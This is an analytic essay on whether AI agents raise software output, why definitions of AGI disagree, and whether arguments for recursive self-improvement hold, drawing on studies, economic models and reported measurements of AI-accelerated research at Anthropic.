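Developers may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway, which would exaggerate the tools' measured effects. Demirer and colleagues checked for this using Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, so this bias could explain part of the increase seen with AI agents but not most of it.

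They explain the gap by human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, test it and decide when to publish it. In economists' terms, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½ · C⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on it, both set to 1 at the start. If C doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If C becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%.

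This shows that bottlenecks could produce a gap of the right size, but it isn't independent evidence that they did, because Demirer and colleagues chose 0.25 to fit the gap. Poor code might produce a similar pattern. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from app stores, where the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

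### What would refute the claim

The small increase in releases doesn't refute the claim that today's models are better at programming than earlier ones. Better programming may not lead to many more releases if other steps in the process are still slow. The study also mostly compares developers who use AI with developers who don't, rather than one model with another.

The gap does count against the broader claim that models are now good at the whole job of producing software. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks". People have to do these because AI isn't good at them. Part of the gap therefore comes from a limit on what the models can do, which a benchmark of only coding problems would miss.

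One of the study's results does compare models. Among developers who adopted Anthropic's tool Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on the number of commits was fairly stable while it ran on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete users in 2022, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise. This is some predictive evidence that Opus 4.5 was better at programming, since the same people made more commits with it. But the evidence covers only about a month, the tool may have improved as well, and the number of commits doesn't measure their quality.

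A randomised trial could refute the claim that B is better than A. Researchers would give developers one model or the other to use on their own projects, in the same harness and without saying which model it was. They would measure how many changes reviewers accepted, how long people spent correcting them, and how many still worked six months later. If B had the higher benchmark score but did no better than A in a large trial, B would not be better at that kind of programming, and the benchmark would have failed to predict this.

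To find out whether bottlenecks explain the missing releases, researchers could track AI-written changes after developers submit them. If the changes wait longer for review but reviewers accept them as often as before, the bottleneck is a shortage of reviewers. If reviewers reject more of them, or if a company doubles its reviewing staff and still releases no more software, the code is probably part of the problem.

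## Why do definitions disagree about whether AI is generally intelligent?

A randomised trial could show which of two models is more useful to programmers, but no trial can show that either is generally intelligent until people agree on what would count. They don't yet, so the same system can meet one definition and fail another. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 57% on one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which requires 100%. It easily meets another, since its supporters think language models had already met it by 2023.

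The disagreement dates back to the origins of the term "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that could work almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. The AI researcher Shane Legg, who didn't know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term in 2001 as a book title. Gubrud's definition is more about replacing people, whereas the book emphasised solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones.

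### Ten abilities and a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed through a century of factor analysis. Ten abilities each count for 10% of the total:

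| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

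Long-term memory storage means keeping new information, such as remembering today what was on a user's grocery list yesterday.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Different weights would change GPT-5's percentage, but it would still fall short of general intelligence because a system that scores zero on memory storage can't reach 100% if memory storage has any weight.

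The choice of abilities to include matters more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that psychologists include. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival score that gives half its weight to sensory and motor ability, so a program with full marks for everything else and none for sensing and moving would get 50%.

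The method of combining the scores matters too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues take an ordinary average. A geometric mean would give GPT-5 a total score of zero, because one of its ten scores is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a total can hide a serious weakness, and recommend publishing the separate scores too.

Hendrycks and colleagues also set a higher threshold than "well-educated adult" suggests. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area. The sample questions cover calculus, the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few graduates would do well on all of them.

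### Profiles instead of a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose comparing AI systems with people one faculty at a time. They list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of these adults the system outperforms.

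The framework describes three possible results and doesn't label any of them AGI. A system below the human median in even one faculty will probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties should do well in many situations. A system that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

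Most people score below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If scores followed a bell curve and any two faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. This doesn't matter if the profile only describes strengths and weaknesses, but requiring a median score in every faculty would be a strange way to define human-level intelligence.

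The two frameworks also treat the software around a model differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a search tool, or a very large amount of text in the prompt, as a way of covering up a poor memory. A chatbot that saves notes about its users might therefore do well on memory in the first framework and badly in the second.

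### Economic work

In OpenAI's Charter, which Business Standard quotes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is unclear whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or pay, and whether manual work counts. Suppose an AI outperforms people at 60% of desk work but no manual work, and desk work is half of all paid work. The AI meets the definition if only desk work counts, but not if manual work counts too, because it then outperforms people at only 30% of the total.

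Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure something other than economic value. They point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The same objection applies to a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which an AI is generally intelligent if it can generate $100 billion in profit.

Business Standard reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0), 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. To apply the Charter's definition, we would also need to know how well people do the same work and how much of the economy it represents.

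Letting an AI run a business is closer to what the Charter describes. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, mentions a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran by itself. The shop lost $62,000 in four months after the AI fell behind on the rent and approved too much time off. One shop is weak evidence, since many shops run by people also lose money.

### The range of tasks

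The easiest definition to satisfy is based on breadth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023) that the language models of the time were already general. They compared them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by modern standards but was already general-purpose because it could run many kinds of program.

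Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that this treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were general but not very good. Agüera y Arcas thinks that learning language let models attempt an open-ended range of tasks. The distinction is useful, but it means a system can be "generally intelligent" and still do most things badly.

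At Astra's launch in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the first AGI, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The definitions give these answers:

| Definition | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, as did the models of 2023 |
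| It scores 100% across ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No published score, but it can't exceed 90% if it still stores no long-term memories |
| It is above the human median in ten faculties (the middle result in Burnell and colleagues' framework) | Unknown, because good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition |
| It outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Unknown, because the work-like tests don't show how much paid work it could do better than people |

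People could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about where the threshold for AGI is. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that AGI hasn't arrived, although 虎嗅网 argues that it does, because people would stop arguing once a system had really reached AGI.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They start from the common idea of a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and require strong performance in several fields.

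Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three levels, according to a University of California article by Erika Johnson. The first is basic literacy and conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few people reach.

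Their best argument is that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence as people. We judge a colleague's intelligence by what she says and does, without examining her brain or expecting her to be good at everything. If that evidence is enough for a person, critics should explain why it isn't enough for a machine. One explanation is that models have been trained on far more exam-like material than any person has seen, so a good result is weaker evidence that they can do other things.

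In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the definition is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence. He also argues that it is too broad, because a mere simulation of intelligence could meet it. He imagines a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and concludes that his yellow metal must be gold. The miner may be right, but his definition can't show it, because it doesn't rule out pyrite (fool's gold).

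Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He sees skill at mathematics or language as a result of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. In his view, computers can only simulate thought because they respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings. He compares them to stage magicians, whose tricks may become more convincing but never become real magic.

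The circularity objection seems answerable, because Chen and colleagues could list the tasks. The gold example is stronger, but a chemist can distinguish gold from pyrite with another test, such as measuring its density, and Feser doesn't offer an equivalent test for intelligence. He says fixing an AI's mistakes would only produce a better simulation.

Apparently no test result would change Feser's verdict, because he considers it a conceptual point about how computers work. A commenter on his post asks whether there is any behaviour that computers will never manage because it requires intelligence. Another replies on Feser's behalf that a machine wouldn't understand what it was doing, however impressive it seemed. If that is his view, only a philosophical argument could change his mind. Such an argument might start from a third commenter's question about how people learn meanings when they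 too receive only physical signals, such as sounds and gestures.

Chen and colleagues' claim is easier to test. Repeated failure by the best models at a kind of mental task that most people can do should count against it, and long-term memory looks like an example. Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia can still be intelligent, which seems right, or that one gap is compatible with "almost all". But unless they say how many gaps would be too many, they can always give the same reply.

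The two sides could therefore agree about everything AI can do. An employer deciding whether to use an AI needs the kind of evidence Chen and colleagues discuss, while Feser's argument matters more to someone asking whether the AI understands its work.

*Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, finds the question itself a bigger problem than Chen and colleagues' answer. It also objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change can mislead because, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, which Chen and colleagues explicitly don't claim.

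### Who moved the goalposts?

People who think AI is already intelligent often accuse sceptics of raising the standard each time machines meet it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes a version of this charge from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that whenever machines acquire an ability that seemed uniquely human, people decide it was only a mechanical skill. Chess became less important in discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2025, few people took much notice when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which.

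Changing the test is sometimes right. People had used chess as a proxy for general thinking, so they could reasonably expect a machine that mastered it to be good at other things. Deep Blue mastered chess but wasn't good at other things, which showed that chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence in machines.

When people abandon a test after a machine passes it, we should ask what passing was supposed to predict and whether that prediction came true. If it was wrong, they have a good reason to change the test. If it was right, or nobody checked, they are probably changing the test to protect a conclusion. Whoever proposes the replacement should say beforehand what passing it would show.

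The Turing test is a mixed case by this criterion. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, led some people to think it understood them although it could do almost nothing else, so there was good reason to distrust short conversations long before GPT-4.5. But GPT-4.5 could also translate, write programs and answer questions on many subjects, so ELIZA's example doesn't justify dismissing it.

Probability provides another check. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is generally intelligent and a 50% chance that it will pass a certain test. If failure would lower the first figure to 10%, success has to raise it to 30%, because the average of the two must equal the 20% she started with:

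0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%.

Anyone who would have treated a system's failure as evidence against its intelligence must treat its success as some evidence for it, unless they also learn something about how the system succeeded, such as that it had already seen the answers.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does fairly well on these checks. They took their list from a theory of human abilities that is older than language models, so they didn't invent the memory requirement in response to models failing it. Leaving out touch and movement made the test easier for AI. Some apparent changes in the definition arise because different people use different definitions, as Gubrud and Legg's colleagues did from the start.

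Enthusiasts can change the standard for AGI too, by lowering it. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally announcing AGI, he replied, according to 虎嗅网, that the term had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. The Charter's definition is much more demanding. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this muddied the debate and that Astra still fell short of conventional definitions. Marcus himself has committed to a standard, as one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

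### Values inside the definitions

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that definitions of AGI differ because people want different things from AI. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "healthy". Anyone who defines such a concept has to decide what is good or important, even if they present the decision as purely technical.

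OpenAI's Charter counts only economically valuable work, which presumably excludes looking after one's own children. Many definitions leave out physical tasks, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Most definitions also test one system alone, though people solve many problems in groups.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also question the common assumption that intelligence is only the ability to achieve whatever goals a system has. A definition could include judging which goals are worth pursuing. An AI that refused a foolish instruction might then score higher than one that carried it out efficiently.

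Choosing a definition of AGI involves values, and a company shouldn't present its own choice as the only scientific one. But some disagreements about AGI are factual. Once people have chosen a list of tasks, whether a system can do them is a factual question, and so is whether its test scores predict its performance at work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) warns that widespread use of the term creates an illusion of consensus. That illusion makes it harder to tell whether people disagree about values or facts.

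### Agreeing on a definition first

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) proposes settling the definition of AGI before judging whether it has arrived. It rates each candidate definition on five criteria, then examines who wrote it, who would gain from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system meets it, and who may change it later.

The proposal illustrates its method with the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported this claim. Definitions based on human psychology or efficient learning did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The claim resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because both mention a well-educated adult, but it requires only "many" tasks, while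 their definition requires all ten abilities.

One researcher chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so we don't yet know whether other people would give the same ratings. Agreeing on a definition in advance is still a good way to stop either side from choosing one to fit the result. It will be difficult where money depends on the answer, and often it isn't necessary. The proposal itself acknowledges that research on how AI systems behave, and on their risks, can continue without a definition of AGI. People writing a law or contract can also often name the specific ability they care about.

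Under Microsoft and OpenAI's agreement, as revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights lasted until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI and a panel of experts confirmed it. The panel would still have needed a definition of AGI to apply. 虎嗅网 reports that the companies have since replaced the AGI condition with a fixed term.

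## Does the argument for self-improving AI rest on one meaning of "intelligence"?

We don't need a definition of AGI to ask whether AI could improve itself. But the best-known argument for explosive self-improvement uses "intelligence" or a similar word at every step, and it works only if the meaning stays the same throughout.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made the argument in a few sentences. In steps, it says:

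1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

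Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 needs more support, and Chalmers (2010) gives some in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. But the process stops there unless the new machine is better at design in particular.

The argument therefore involves three abilities: the one at which the machine is better than people, the ability to design AI, and the one that improves in the new machine. For the argument to work, these must be the same ability, or at least rise together. Suppose an AI is better than anyone at designing chess programs, and it designs the best chess program ever. A more intelligent designer has produced a more intelligent machine, but "intelligent" means good at design when applied to the designer and good at chess when applied to the program. The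 chess program can't design anything, so there is no intelligence explosion.

Good's definition avoids this problem for the first machine by requiring it to surpass people at everything. But the definition compares machines only with people, so the first machine's successor could be much better at physics and no better at design, and still count as ultraintelligent.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

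1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, deliberate prevention and a lack of motivation to build the next system.

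Chalmers defends the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce something similar. The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can easily improve. Having children, for example, produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it wouldn't produce geniuses. Chalmers expects a learning algorithm to leave more room for improvement.

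The third premise relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if each improvement leads to a smaller one, or if more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers.

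Chalmers also gives a version for people who doubt that any single property deserves the name "intelligence". It requires a self-amplifying capacity, G, which means that people can create systems with more G than they have, and those systems can create others with proportionately more again. His example is programming ability. If people at level 100 can build a programmer at level 110, that programmer can build one at level 121 or higher. If G grows by 10% per generation, it rises 100-fold in 49 generations.

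This version also requires a capacity H that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and a link between G and H. The link can be loose, as long as enough G would produce any given level of H.

This argument clearly improves on Good's because it separates two claims that the word "intelligence" combines. It also avoids Hanson's complaint that "intelligence" just means "betterness", since G can be a single skill. But a loose link between G and H doesn't show that H would rise quickly. Suppose H starts at 1 and gains one point each time G multiplies by ten. If G grew by 10% per generation, H would take about 2,400 generations to rise 100-fold. Programming ability could therefore explode while science progressed slowly. Chalmers accepts that the strength of these correlations is an open question, and finds a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be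 happy.

### Shrinking gains

Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how each gain compares with the last. In this table, a system starts at 100 on some scale and its first gain is always 10 points.

| Later gains | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is half the last (10, 5, 2.5 …) | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| The nth gain is 10/n (10, 5, 3.3 …) | 129 | 152 | None |
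| Each is 10 points | 200 | 1,100 | None |
| Each is 10% of the current level | 259 | about 1.4 million | None |

When each gain is half the last, the total improvement approaches but never exceeds 20%. (If each percentage applies to the new level instead of the original one, the total approaches 21%.) When each gain is at least as large as the last, the total has no limit. The total also has no limit when the gains are 10/n, but the system would take 12,367 generations to double its score. The first two rows both start with gains of 10 and 5, so someone who had seen only two generations couldn't tell them apart.

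The statement that more intelligent machines design more intelligent machines is compatible with all four rows, so we need measurements to find out which row applies.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he doubts that they would prevent an explosion. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This example shows that a small advantage can have a large effect, but an explosion also requires the next advantage to have an equally large effect, which the example doesn't show.

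Chalmers also treats speed separately from intelligence. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and they do that work themselves. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, which adds up to four years. In practice, physical limits would end the process. But a machine that thinks the same thoughts faster is not more intelligent in his sense, so faster research does not necessarily show that the researchers are better.

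The choice of scale matters too. Chalmers notes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. Hutter wrote *Can intelligence explode?* (2012) partly because he thought Chalmers had not addressed what it could mean for intelligence to explode. On the universal intelligence measure Hutter developed with Legg, no agent can score above 1, so gains must eventually shrink however powerful the machines become. Anyone who predicts an explosion should therefore name the scale and explain why growth on it matters.

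### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that the claim rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" and that Chalmers's defence doesn't overcome the case for scepticism. He treats general intelligence as the quantity that is supposed to grow. Saying that it will grow by orders of magnitude requires a ratio scale, and nobody has one for general intelligence.

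Thorstad doubts the argument partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The best answer is that the supply of researchers can grow too. Chip density kept doubling because companies hired more people, and an AI company can run more copies of a model much faster than it can train more scientists. So the outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

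He also argues that a process can go no faster than its slowest step allows. If AI writes experimental code instantly but the experiments still take a month, progress soon stops speeding up. Companies can reply that they will work on whichever step is slowest. When METR examined Anthropic, it saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, although Infobae reports that METR had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

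Another objection is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in performance, as with chess programs. This objection is less convincing because it depends on how performance is measured. A steady rise in chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

Thorstad seems right that Good and Chalmers give little evidence about how fast the gains from self-improvement would grow. But his objections don't show that the gains would shrink, and more data should help us find out whether they would.

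### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the dispute into a calculation. They say Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", because even if AI could do all AI research, it might face bottlenecks or new ideas might get harder to find. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

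Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level. Improving A affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI models more capable, so they are more help to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. If C is the capability of the models, acceleration sustains itself when

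(effect of A on research) + (effect of C on research) × (effect of A on C) > 1.

For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of capability on research is 0.8, and the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8. Efficiency keeps improving, but its growth rate falls by about 13% each time efficiency doubles. If models become more useful and the effect of capability on research rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1, and the growth rate instead rises by about 7% with each doubling.

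Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% since coding agents became available. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity and 15% to a fourfold one. In September 2026 they therefore judged that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but that it was getting stronger and might soon sustain itself.

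The estimate is very rough because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which METR considers weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. But people may misjudge how much AI helps them, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

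Even if the total rises above 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" if AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that use equal computing power, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, the speed-up that Claude Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's training-code task. The whole process then becomes less than twice as efficient, because the other step still uses as much computing power as before.

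They also separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the economy. This resembles Chalmers's distinction between G and H. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research, so AI could improve at AI research at an accelerating rate without doing so at most other work. They think this could happen if computers surpass people at well-defined optimisation but lack the data to do the same in other practical areas.

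### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at least at the next level down, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

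IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The ratings of Claude's role therefore depend partly on Claude's own judgement, and an outside check on a sample of them would help.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. If the 26% had taken 26% of the time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, because people have to check Claude's work.

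Anthropic has a separate test for speed, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other inputs.

Whether Anthropic has met these conditions became less clear and then changed within a few months:

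- In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models already had.
- In September, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi reports, which didn't establish a doubling.
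- On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before.
- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as relying on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

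METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR's benchmark analysis suggests, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is a large speed-up but not quite a doubling.

The benchmark figure also varies with the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

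Anthropic's announcement is partly a forecast, so results from current models can't refute it, but those from the next few models could if Anthropic says how fast it expects them to improve.

### What would confirm or refute an explosion

A doubling in the rate of progress is some evidence for Good's argument, because it suggests that AI is already helping to improve AI. But it doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 20, they could go on gaining 20 indefinitely. Cotra says that on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year "if acceleration compounds", but the doubling test doesn't show whether it does.

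An AI company could test this directly. It would give equally skilled teams the same computing budget and six months to improve the method for training a model. One team would have the help of an older model and another the help of a newer one, each starting from the method that produced its model. The team with the newer model would have better help, but its remaining problems would probably be harder. The company would then measure how much each team had reduced the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability. That reduction is a ratio, so percentage gains have a clear meaning.

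A percentage gain that stayed the same or grew over several generations would support Chalmers's claim that there is a self-amplifying capacity, at least over the range tested. Only a growing gain would show self-sustaining acceleration. If the gain fell each time, the claim that AI research was accelerating by itself would be false for that range. To test the link with other abilities, people outside the company could choose tasks in advance that have little to do with programming or training AI, and check whether each new model improved on them at a similar pace.

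The two sides should also agree beforehand on what counts as a defeater. Chalmers rules out defining a defeater as anything that prevents an explosion, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Slower progress wouldn't refute the argument if it happened because Anthropic deliberately slowed its research, as its chief executive has urged the industry to do. But shrinking gains would be evidence against the argument if companies were still trying as hard as they could.

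Companies could make a rougher test possible without running the experiment. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers.
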